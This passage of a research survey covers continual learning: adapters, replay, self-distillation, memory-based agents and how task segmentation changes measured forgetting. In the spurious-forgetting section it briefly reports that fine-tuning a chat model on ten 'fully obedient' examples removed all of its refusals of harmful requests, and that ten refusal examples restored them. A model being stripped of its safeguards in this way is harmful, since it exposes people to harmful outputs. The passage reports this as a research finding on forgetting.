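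Leaked images seem to be easier for a model. In one comparison in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025), a CLIP-style model's accuracy was 14.11 points higher on ImageNet images that had leaked into its pretraining data than on the rest. Some of that gap could arise because widely copied images show their subjects more clearly.

The original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), reports that across 35 test datasets, an average of 3.2% of the images overlapped with the pretraining data. At that rate, even a 14-point advantage on the overlapping images would raise overall accuracy by less than half a point. But this check looked for duplicate images, so it does not measure what the model had already learned about the classes.

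*Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* provides a stronger test by removing pretraining. It applies a prototype classifier with a shared covariance to random functions of the raw pixels. The classifier learned one class at a time, in one pass through the data, without storing images. It scored 98.3% on MNIST and 28.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 98.3% and 33.0% for a network trained for one pass on shuffled data. The same kind of classifier reached 86.8% on CIFAR-100 with pretrained features. Pretraining therefore explains most of the accuracy on CIFAR-100, but the protection against forgetting comes from the running sums.

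*Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning* (2026) extends this approach by combining several untrained feature extractors with classifiers that update from running sums, again without replay or task boundaries.

### Data unlike the pretraining images

Frozen features may not capture what matters in a distant domain, and McDonnell and colleagues say their method relies completely on a good general feature extractor. Nearest class means reached only 37.7% accuracy on Cars, but much of the shortfall came from the classifier. Correcting for correlations between the features raised accuracy to 62.2% with no random layer and no adaptation, so the features contained more information about cars than the plain means could use.

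Adapting the model on the first task helps only if that task resembles the later ones. On DomainNet, where each task has a different style of image, adaptation raised RanPAC's accuracy only from 64.7% to 66.6%.

Adapting the features throughout the stream creates another problem, which *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) calls prototype drift. Suppose the learner stores A's mean as (2, 1), and later training shifts the features of A's images by (3, 1). A typical image of A now has features (5, 2). If the learner then stores B's mean as (6, 3), the image's squared distance is 10 from A's outdated mean and 2 from B's, so the learner classifies it as B. The learner cannot recompute A's mean without A's images.

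*Rehearsal-free and Task-free Online Continual Learning With Contrastive Prompt* (2025) combines both approaches by selecting a prompt and then finding the nearest class mean. Its class means could drift in the same way if the prompts change after the learner records the means.

### One class at a time

Prompt methods can also fail when tasks are very small. *Random Representations* tested them on streams that began with two classes and then added one class per task. Most of them performed very poorly, while classifiers on frozen features continued to do well. The paper's explanation is that a prompt trained on only two classes produces features that help little with later classes, unlike a prompt trained to separate many.

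Continuing to see images of old classes seems to prevent this collapse in some methods but not in all. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025), which introduced MISA, also added one class at a time, but images of earlier classes could still appear. On CIFAR-100, DualPrompt reached 79.1% and MISA 83.7%. On ImageNet-R, DualPrompt reached 31.2% and MISA 42.7%, but MVP scored only 5.2%.

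SinglePrompt would learn nothing if every batch contained only one class. After masking, that class would be the only possible answer and get a probability of 100%, so the loss and its gradient would be zero. A prototype classifier can still learn from such a batch, because updating a class's mean requires only images of that class.

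## Language models, where the prompt often states the task

A language model can often read the task in its prompt, whereas an image classifier has to infer it from the picture or receive it as an extra input. "Translate this paragraph into French" and "Summarise this paragraph in one sentence" can precede the same paragraph and require different answers. The instruction then serves as the task identity, which task-incremental learning writes as C in the mapping X × C → Y. *CITB* (2023), a benchmark for models that learn to follow new instructions one task after another, describes the model as I × X → Y, with the instruction I in place of the task index. *ConTinTin* (2022) also classifies learning from a series of instructions as a task-incremental problem.

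According to *Continuum* (2021), a model strictly needs a task label at test time only when it must be told what to do, as with a robot that has learned both to walk and to jump. Users of a language model already supply this information when they say what they want. An instruction can also describe a task the model has never trained on, which a numeric task label can't do.

### Prompts that do not reveal the change

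An instruction works as a task label only if it differs when the right answer differs. These invented prompts show where that holds and where it fails:

| Prompt | What changes over time | Does the prompt reveal it? | Closest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Translate this" or "Summarise this" | The operation the user wants | Yes | Task-incremental |
| "Which department should handle this message?" | The company adds departments | Only if it lists them | Class-incremental |
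| "Explain what a function is" | The users, from programmers to schoolchildren | Only through its wording | Domain-incremental |
| "Who is the mayor?" | The mayor, after an election | Only if it gives a date | None of the three |

The change in users is domain-incremental only if one good explanation serves both groups.

The new mayor example differs from the three settings, where old answers are assumed to stay correct. The model should replace the old answer, so a method that protects it is harmful. If the prompt includes "in 2024", the date becomes part of the input and the model can keep both answers.

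Raw text contains no instruction. *TiC-LM* (2025) trains language models on 114 successive collections of web pages, divided only by date. The subjects and their proportions change together from one collection to the next.

### One adapter per task

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fine-tunes a language model by freezing a weight matrix W and learning an addition AB, where A has only r columns and B only r rows. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and r = 8, LoRA trains 16,384 numbers instead of about a million.

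O-LoRA, from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, gives each task its own adapter and freezes it when the task ends. While training adapter t, it adds this penalty to the loss:

λ Σ ‖AᵢᵀAₜ‖², summed over all earlier tasks i

The penalty is zero when the columns of Aₜ are perpendicular to those of every earlier adapter. At test time, the model adds up all the adapters, so it does not have to choose one.

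Perpendicular adapters can still interfere. Suppose a layer has two outputs, and the first adapter adds (3, 0) for an input from its own task. The second adapter can change only the second output, but it might add (0, 1.5) for that same input. The next layer then receives an output changed by (3, 1.5) instead of (3, 0).

The table shows average final accuracy with T5-large, a model with under a billion weights, on short sequences of text-classification tasks and on sequences of 15 tasks.

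| Method | Needs a task index at test time | Short sequences | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | No | 28.5% | 7.4% |
| New adapter per task, no penalty | No | 66.4% | 61.2% |
| O-LoRA | No | 75.8% | 69.6% |
| Separate prompt per task | Yes | 75.1% | 77.9% |
| Separate model per task | Yes | 70.0% | 78.1% |
| Joint training | No | 80.0% | 76.5% |

Freezing the old adapters accounts for most of the improvement over sequential fine-tuning, and the penalty adds another eight or nine points. With 15 tasks, O-LoRA is still about eight points behind the methods that receive the task index.

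Wang and colleagues say that their model predicts labels without being given the task's identity, but each prompt contains a definition of the task and a list of the allowed answers. A prompt that offers "positive" and "negative" as options reveals much of what a task index would. Without this guidance, the model may give a related word that is not a valid label, an error that *GRID* calls label drift.

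### Routing between adapters

A model can weight its adapters by their relevance to the input instead of adding them all up. GainLoRA does this by training a small gating network for each task. Training a new gate can disrupt the old ones, so the gates also need protection against forgetting.

Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-LoRA*, avoid training a router:

1. They average the vectors that the model's frozen first layer assigns to the words of each training text.
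2. After each task, they group these averages into clusters and store the cluster centres. All tasks share one covariance matrix, which they update from running statistics.
3. At test time, they calculate how probable the new text is under each task's clusters, and turn the results into task probabilities.
4. They blend the adapters in proportion to these probabilities.

The first layer never changes, so the stored centres can't become outdated the way prototypes do when features drift. On 15 tasks that included dialogue and summarisation, Latent-LoRA averaged 48.6 with T5-large, compared with 46.8 for GainLoRA and 27.9 for O-LoRA. Average forgetting was 0.01 points for Latent-LoRA, 2.1 for GainLoRA and 17.2 for O-LoRA. If the texts include the instructions, much of the router's success may come from recognising their wording. The router might do worse when two tasks share an instruction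 and differ only in their data.

These methods use different cues:

| Method | In training | At test time |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter for everything | None | None |
| O-LoRA | Boundaries | None; it adds up all adapters |
| GainLoRA | Boundaries | None; learned gates weight the adapters |
| Latent-LoRA | Boundaries | None; it infers the task from the text |
| FiUni | None; it detects changes | None; it adds up all adapters |

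*Mixtures of SubExperts for Large Language Continual Learning* (2025) calls this kind of learning task-agnostic, even though the learner is given the task identity during training. *Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* (2026) also trains task-specific modules and chooses among them without a task index at test time. On TRACE, the eight-task collection on which Han and colleagues tested FiUni, its method lost 1.3 to 2.2 points on earlier tasks, while most of the other adapter methods lost 8 to 15.

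### Lost knowledge or lost access to it

A clear instruction doesn't stop training from changing how the model responds to it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether a model that stops answering correctly has lost the facts or only the ability to use them. They invented biographies so that they could control what the model knew:

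1. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people.
2. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people.
3. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people.

In the first 150 steps of the last stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues then briefly retrained the model on questions about half of those people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and could still reach 96% when the retraining began at the end of the last stage. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts. The difference in scoring can't explain the recovery, because the recovered figures use a stricter test. They require the whole answer to be right, while the 10% counts only its first token (a word or part of a word).

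Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to the task. They found something similar in a chat model that initially refused every harmful request in a test. After training on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, it refused none. Training it on ten refusals then brought its refusal rate back to about 99%.

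The facts survive, but keeping them accessible is still difficult. On the biographies, sequential fine-tuning ended at 11% accuracy on the original people and elastic weight consolidation at 13%. Freezing the model's lowest layers gave 44%, and replaying 20% of the old questions gave 77%. Freezing the layers from the start requires no boundary signal, but its best result also relied on stopping training once accuracy on the new people passed 99%.

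### Learning from the model's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of answers that someone else wrote. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model and raises the probability of those that earn a reward. Researchers call training on the model's own current answers "on-policy" training.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using a model with 3 billion weights. They trained dozens of models with different settings, and the reinforcement learning runs rewarded only correct answers. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on older benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

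Their explanation is that many different answers can be correct, and reinforcement learning favours those the model already tends to give. Suppose a model gives four answers probabilities of 40%, 10%, 30% and 20%, and only the first two are correct. The smallest change that makes it always correct raises those two to 80% and 20%. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always use the second answer pushes that answer towards 100%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, weighted by the new probabilities, is 0.69 after the smallest change and 2.30 if the second answer reaches 100%.

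This divergence, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the answers used for training seem to matter more than the algorithm. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly, and that the divergence did not fully predict forgetting.

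Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which many tasks lack. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar effect from examples. The method uses the same model as both student and teacher. The student gets only the question and writes an answer. The teacher also gets a worked example, and training moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. Before this training, the model solved 42% of problems on a tool-use test, but 100% when given the relevant example.

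A model trained this way learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning one after another while keeping the earlier skills. Shenfeld and colleagues also taught a model about natural disasters that occurred after its pretraining. The table shows how often its answers were fully correct and its accuracy on questions that used the new facts only indirectly.

| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
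|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training; the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On the science questions, self-distillation scored lower than supervised fine-tuning when both used a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points higher at 7 billion parameters and seven points higher at 14 billion.

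### Was supervised fine-tuning badly tuned?

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that much of the forgetting in these comparisons came from the training settings. In one case, supervised fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored one point lower on the new task but preserved nine more points on old abilities. They chose each method's settings by the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in old abilities. The table shows the results in percentage points for a 7-billion-weight model.

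| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss on old abilities | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss on old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods perform similarly on science and tool use, but self-distillation is clearly better on the bar exam and works across a wider range of learning rates. On-policy training therefore seems helpful but not essential. *RL's Razor* also tried many settings and still found an advantage for reinforcement learning, so poor tuning may not explain every earlier result.

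None of these training procedures needs a task index or a boundary signal. But choosing the settings in this way requires tests of the abilities to be preserved, and those tests are another kind of information about earlier tasks. Joshi and colleagues used nine categories of test, although three were enough to select the same settings. They also looked for warning signs that would not require such tests, in the training loss and in how far the weights moved, but found none. They do not report trying the divergence on the new task, which *RL's Razor* proposes as a predictor for this situation.

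### Updating a few memory slots

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, limit interference by changing very few weights. They replace one layer of a language model with a memory of a million slots, of which each token reads only a few. For each batch, the method updates the slots with the highest scores:

(slot's share of the batch's reads) × log[(N + 1)/(n + 1)]

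Here N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample, and n is how many of them use the slot. With N = 1,000, a slot that every reference batch uses scores zero, even if it accounts for 1% of the current reads. A slot that accounts for 0.1% of the current reads scores 0.0046 if only nine reference batches use it. The method updates the second slot first, because changing it should do less harm to general abilities.

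Lin and colleagues taught a model 1,000 facts one at a time. Its score on a separate set of questions fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. The sparse method does not rely on task boundaries, since it scores each batch separately. However, its reference sample stays fixed, so it protects the model's initial knowledge better than facts added later. A new fact could overwrite an earlier one that uses the same slots.

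The original experiments used a model pretrained with the memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to existing pretrained models and also reports fast learning with little forgetting.

### Replay when the old data are the whole web

Replay also reduces forgetting in continued pretraining, where a model is trained further on large amounts of new text. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on English, then French, then German. For a model with 99 million weights, the final loss on English was 4.70 without replay, 4.03 with 25% replay and 3.60 with 50%. A model with 560 million weights and no replay reached 4.20, so either amount of replay lowered the loss more than making the model nearly six times larger.

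The amount of replay a model needs depends on how the data changes. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which moving from English to German text required more replay than moving between two English collections. This makes it hard to choose a fixed proportion of replay in advance. *Replay on Demand* (2026) instead measures how far the loss on old text has risen above the original model's loss, and uses the increase to decide when to replay. This measurement replaces a signal that marks task boundaries, but it can detect only forgetting that shows up in the available old text.

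If the original data are unavailable, the model can generate its own. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a small model learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000 in turn, and replaying examples it had generated itself eliminated forgetting. On the invented biographies, the same method reached only 19% accuracy on the original people. Fewer than a fifth of the generated questions and answers passed a check for format, duplicates and matches to real data. Replaying generated examples evidently preserves a general rule more easily than thousands of separate facts.

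Another approach stores old questions and replays them with the model's own answers. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reduced the average loss on earlier TRACE tasks from 13.9 points to 0.65 by replaying 10% of the old data, and to 2.3 by replaying 1%. The method must distinguish old questions from new ones, but it doesn't need a task label for each old question.

Developers also use replay in practice. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes training an open model, Nemotron 3 Super, further on a mixture of new data, some of its original training data, and text the unmodified model had generated.

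### Leaving the weights alone

A system can also keep its weights fixed and store what it learns as text. This was still usual in January 2026, when Shenfeld and colleagues described deployed models as adapting through prompts and retrieval but not through weight updates. New text can't overwrite the weights, but the system still has to find the right notes and recognise which are out of date.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such systems learn from experience in six fields, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. Each task is a series of related problems with a hidden structure that the system can discover only by working on them. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent earns a higher reward for using fewer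 queries. Halfway through, the tables and columns change, and the agent has to notice that some of what it learned no longer applies.

A strong model could score well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues also run each system on every problem with no memory of the others. The gain is

(reward with memory − reward without memory) / (maximum reward − reward without memory)

If a system earns 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 25%. The table shows results for some of the systems, which used models released in early 2026. "Full history" keeps the whole conversation in the prompt, and "notepad" has the model maintain its own notes. Mem0 and ACE are dedicated memory systems, while Claude Code is a coding agent that condenses its history as it grows.

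| Model | System | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% | $13.3 |
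| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% | $15.2 |

The best system captured only a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory. The best result did come from keeping the full history, but Mem0 matched the full history with GPT-5.4, and the notepad slightly outperformed it with Gemini. The series contain only tens of problems, which also favours keeping everything. A history covering months of work might not fit in the prompt. The benchmark results do not yet include methods that update the weights, so they can't show whether such methods would do better.

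Some systems did well only while conditions stayed the same. When given the full history, GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing on the first problem after a change, so its advantage came from feedback it received afterwards. Asawa and colleagues also saw systems hold on to early mistakes despite evidence against them.

A system that keeps the full history doesn't need task cues to decide what to store, but the model then has to work out which parts apply to the current problem. Mem0 does this explicitly by retrieving the ten most relevant memories, which amounts to task inference. In the experiment on natural disasters, the score of 91% without training depended on a retriever that always supplied the right article, which a real retriever would not do. This is equivalent to giving a multi-headed network the task index.

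Relevance is also a poor guide when a fact has changed. A search for "Who is the mayor?" may return two equally relevant notes, one naming the old mayor and one naming the new. If each note has a date, the model can choose the later one, but it still has to work out whether the mayor changed or the newer note is wrong.

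## What counts as a task, and how the choice changes measured forgetting

TiC-LM, the benchmark of dated web pages, divides its text into 114 collections, but someone could divide the same text by year or by subject instead. The choice can change how much forgetting a test measures, even if the learner receives no information about the divisions.

### Stream, cut and learner

Korte and colleagues argue that researchers impose tasks on a stream rather than find them there. They separate three things that descriptions of experiments often run together:

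- **The stream** is the data in the order in which they actually arrive.
- **The cut** divides the stream into segments. Segments with the same label make up a task.
- **The learner** is the model, with its current weights, its training rule and its access to past data and task cues.

Terms such as "similarity" mean different things when applied to the data stream, the tasks and the learner's features. In the stream from a street camera, for example, noon and midnight look very different. If each day is a task, every task contains both, and neighbouring tasks are much alike, but if each hour is a task, the noon and midnight tasks differ sharply. A learner whose features ignore brightness might still treat those two tasks as nearly the same.

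Tasks can be defined at different levels of detail, and no level is obviously correct. Korte and colleagues point out that the same movement could be described as locomotion, running or extending a leg, and each could be a task. Detecting task boundaries automatically still requires someone to choose what counts as a change, and different criteria give different boundaries.

### A network that follows a moving target

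The experiment used two small networks, a teacher and a student, to test the effect of these choices. The teacher's 1,474 weights move along a smooth path, so the function it computes changes gradually. The student is trained with Adam to reproduce the teacher's outputs, with no protection against forgetting.

The researchers made tasks by sampling the teacher at 5, 10 or 50 evenly spaced points on the path. The student always got 10,000 training examples in total, which meant 2,000 per task with 5 tasks and 200 with 50. After the last task, they measured the student's error on every task and averaged it over five random initialisations.

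When the path was cut into smaller tasks, the student did worse on the parts that differed most from the last task and better on the parts that resembled it, including parts learned much earlier. Reversing the task order reversed this pattern, and shuffling the tasks removed it. When the teacher travelled further, the error rose across all tasks.

However, the 5-task and 50-task versions have only the two ends of the path in common, so the student learned from mostly different teachers in each. The student also made ten passes through each task before moving on, so the number of tasks determined how long it repeated the same examples. The experiment shows that how researchers build tasks from a changing source affects what a network retains, but it does not isolate the effect of the boundaries.

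Korte and colleagues also predict that if the way the data is divided into tasks does not affect training, changing the division will change forgetting scores but not the loss or accuracy on each example.

### Two learners that swap places

An invented example shows why. Two learners train on a four-week stream without task information. The table gives their accuracy on each week's data, measured at the end of that week and of each later week.

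| Learner | Same week | One week later | Two weeks later | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Q | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |

If each week is a task, P's average forgetting is 30 points and Q's is 20. If each task instead lasts two weeks, P's score on the first task at the end of week 2 is 75%, the average of 60% on week 1 and 90% on week 2. At the end of week 4, P scores 60% on both week 1 and week 2, so its forgetting is 15 points. Q's score on the first task falls from 85% to 65%, so its forgetting is still 20 points.

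P therefore forgets more than Q under one cut and less under the other, although neither network has changed. With the longer task, part of P's loss is not counted because it happens before the first measurement. Average final accuracy is 67.5% for P and 75% for Q under both cuts. This average would also depend on the cut if tasks within a cut had different lengths, because it usually gives every task the same weight.

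### A cut can cause forgetting by itself

In most experiments, dividing the data into tasks also affects training, because the learner can use only one segment at a time. Lee and Storkey (2023), in *Chunking*, measured this effect by dividing image datasets into ten portions with the same mixture of classes, so the distribution stayed the same throughout. On CIFAR-100, the replay method DER++ scored 63.35%, compared with 73.72% for ordinary training on all the data at once. When the ten portions contained different classes, it scored 53.00%. About half of the drop from 73.72% to 53.00% therefore occurred without any change in the distribution.

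A network trained on 50 such portions with no protection against forgetting reached 100% accuracy on each portion's training images. Its accuracy on those images then quickly fell to about its accuracy on images it had never seen. Methods designed for continual learning did no better than plain training in these tests, except for replay when the portions were so small that its stored examples added noticeably to them.

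### Network traffic in windows of 9, 30 and 44 days

Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, studied how a real stream is divided into tasks. Their data cover 40 weeks of traffic from a Czech university internet provider, recorded every ten minutes for 100 busy addresses. A small transformer used two days of measurements to predict the next value of one measured quantity, the average duration.

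The researchers kept the stream, the model and the training budget fixed, and divided the 40 weeks into windows of 9, 30 or 44 days, which gives about 31, 9 or 6 tasks. Each length is a whole number of weeks plus two days, so the starting weekday shifts by two days from one task to the next, whatever the length. The table shows the average squared error, multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better).

| Method | 9 days | 30 days | 44 days |
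|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 |
| Experience replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 |
| Learning without forgetting | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 |

Elastic weight consolidation has the highest error with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks. With 9-day or 30-day tasks, fine-tuning's error is within 0.06 of the best method's, so protection against forgetting seems pointless at those lengths. With 44-day tasks, however, elastic weight consolidation's error is 11% lower than fine-tuning's.

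The values of the other two measures, forgetting and backward transfer, also changed. The researchers computed both from errors instead of accuracies, but lower forgetting and higher backward transfer are still better.

| Method | Forgetting: 9 days | 30 days | 44 days | Backward transfer: 9 days | 30 days | 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 | 0.36 | 0.10 | −5.65 |
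| Experience replay | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 | 1.67 | 0.45 | −1.95 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Learning without forgetting | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Performance on old tasks improves under every method in the 9-day results, most of all under replay, but replay makes it worse in the 44-day results.

Three methods kept the same order under all three cuts, with learning without forgetting having the lowest error, followed by fine-tuning and then replay. Some of the changes in rank among the methods may be noise, because the gaps with shorter tasks are small and the results don't include the spread over repeated runs. The advantage of more than three points for the two protective methods at 44 days is less likely to be noise.

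Errors in different columns are not on the same scale, because Filat and colleagues divided the target by its highest training value within each task. A forecast that is wrong by 5 units has a squared error of 0.01 if that peak is 50, but 0.0025 if it is 100. Longer tasks tend to contain higher peaks, which make the scaled errors smaller, so the scaling probably doesn't explain why errors rose at 44 days, but it makes the size of the rise unreliable. Comparisons within a column don't have this problem.

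The researchers also propose a check that requires no training. It moves each boundary at random by up to a day and measures how much this changes the differences between tasks, both neighbouring and further apart. The average change was 0.12 for 9-day tasks, 0.08 for 30-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks. By this standard the 44-day cut is the most robust, yet the methods' results differed most on it. The check can reveal that a boundary is awkwardly placed, but not whether a ranking will hold for tasks of another length.

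Other experiments also suggest that measured forgetting depends on how the data is divided into tasks. According to Korte and colleagues, Jhajj and Lin found about 9.8 points more forgetting when they divided a knowledge graph by type of relation than when they divided it at random. *STABLE* (Li, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain LoRA training scored 64.34% on ImageNet-R with 10 tasks but 0.66% with 100, where guessing would score 0.5%. The two runs used different pretrained models, but that is unlikely to explain a drop almost to chance.

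Choices other than how the data is divided into tasks can also change how methods rank. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) varied how many of a network's layers were trainable and found that the ranking of five methods often changed.

### Natural boundaries

The case against relying on a single cut is this:

1. Forgetting compares a model's performance on the same segment at different times.
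2. A stream usually has several valid segmentations.
3. Measured forgetting differs between them.
4. A ranking of methods under one segmentation may therefore fail under another.

The second premise is questionable because some task boundaries are not arbitrary. For example, a shop may add a new product line on 1 March, or a factory may replace a temperature sensor overnight. Splitting the data a week before or after such a change puts old and new data in the same task, which is a good reason to split it at the change itself.

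But a natural boundary fixes only one dividing line. The new sensor doesn't determine whether the two previous years are one task or eight. Even if something had changed at the end of week 2 in the example of P and Q, both cuts have a boundary there, and they still give opposite rankings of the learners. The argument applies unless natural boundaries fix the whole division, as they might for a shop that adds one product line each quarter and changes little else.

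Measured forgetting also depends on what changed. Cossu and colleagues distinguish virtual drift, which brings new kinds of input but leaves old answers correct, from real drift, which changes the right answer for inputs the model has already seen. The product line is an example of virtual drift. If the old sensor reported Celsius and the new one reports Fahrenheit, that is real drift, because a reading of 80 no longer means that the machine is overheating. A forgetting score based on the old labels would penalise the model for learning the new scale.

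### Boundaries that only the evaluator sees

An evaluator can use task boundaries without giving the learner any task information, as long as they are hidden from the learner. But hiding the boundaries doesn't make the score stable, since P and Q had no access to them either.

Some evaluations don't require dividing the stream into tasks. In test-then-train evaluation, which Cossu and colleagues describe as standard in research on data streams, the model predicts each example before training on it. This measures how fast the model adapts, but a model that forgets everything from earlier in the stream can score well if old data never return. Accuracy on a fixed test set covering the whole stream measures what the model can still do, but doesn't distinguish forgetting from never having learned. An evaluator who wants a forgetting score can save accuracies at short intervals, compute the score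 under several divisions of the stream, and check whether the ranking of methods stays the same.

### Sudden drops between tests

Testing at short intervals also reveals temporary drops in accuracy that tests at the end of each task can miss. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested networks after every training step. Accuracy on old tasks fell sharply when a new task began, then partly or fully recovered. They named this the stability gap and found it with replay, gradient episodic memory, learning without forgetting, elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence.

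With replay on 20 tasks of small photographs, final accuracy averaged 32.9%, while the lowest accuracy reached on each earlier task averaged 0.5%. On rotated digits, increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final accuracy by 6.6 points and the average lowest accuracy by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

The two-weight example shows one cause. A's gradient is zero when task A ends, so the network's first step on B follows B's gradient alone, even if it trains on the sum of both losses. That step raises A's loss from 0 to 0.202. A's gradient is then no longer zero and starts to counteract B's. A's loss drops to 0.134 on the next step and eventually settles at 0.164, so a test at the end of B would miss the peak.

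Better replay can't fully close the stability gap, because *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) found it even when the network kept training on all the earlier data. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, also found it with four reinforcement-learning algorithms on simple balancing problems, even though their agents received the task identity and kept practising every earlier task. For two of the algorithms, networks whose weights lay on a straight line between those before and after a new task did almost as well on the first task as the networks at either end, so there was a path that avoided the drop in performance, but training did not follow it.

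*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a much smaller drop on Split CIFAR-10 when the loss changes gradually at each task switch. The experiment used known task boundaries.

De Lange and colleagues also define windowed forgetting, which doesn't assume a stream divided into tasks. It is the largest fall in accuracy within a fixed number of consecutive tests, averaged over the evaluation sets, which someone still has to choose. If successive scores on one set are 90%, 88%, 40%, 70% and 85%, forgetting from first to last is 5 points, but windowed forgetting over three tests is 50. For a model in use while it learns, the 50-point drop may matter more than the 5-point one, especially if an attacker can cause the change in the data that triggers it.

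### Task knowledge hidden in the settings

A learner that receives no task cues can still benefit from task information through its hyperparameters. *Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning* tuned each algorithm separately for every dataset and every way of splitting it into tasks, because a few large tasks and many small ones probably need different hyperparameters. The chosen values therefore carry information about the split. *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a tuning procedure that starts a new search at the beginning of each task, which a learner without task boundaries could not do.

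Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tested how much tuning and testing a method on the same task sequence inflates its results. They chose hyperparameters on one set of classes, then applied them to a sequence built from different classes. In more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading class-incremental methods failed to match their reported performance, and the newest were especially likely to fail. Both sequences had the same number of tasks and classes per task, so even this stricter test assumes that the designer knows in advance how the data will be divided into tasks.

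Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024), however, compared tuning on the whole sequence with more realistic options, such as tuning on the first task only, in *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*. They found that none was consistently better on the usual benchmarks. With ten tasks and 30 candidate settings, first-task tuning takes about 40 rounds of training on a task instead of about 300. This result is compatible with the previous finding because the first task comes from the same dataset as the rest, so tuning on it may be enough to fit the settings to that dataset. Lee and colleagues conclude that the field needs benchmarks that can distinguish between these options.

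Tuning on the first task still requires knowing when that task ends. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement by allowing tuning only on a fixed percentage of the agent's experience. Under that limit, two standard algorithms generally did poorly, while methods that preserve a network's ability to learn did surprisingly well.

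### What a fair task-agnostic test must state

- **What the learner was told.** This covers identities and boundaries, in training and at test time, and anything that could reveal them, such as labels, grouped test images or resets.
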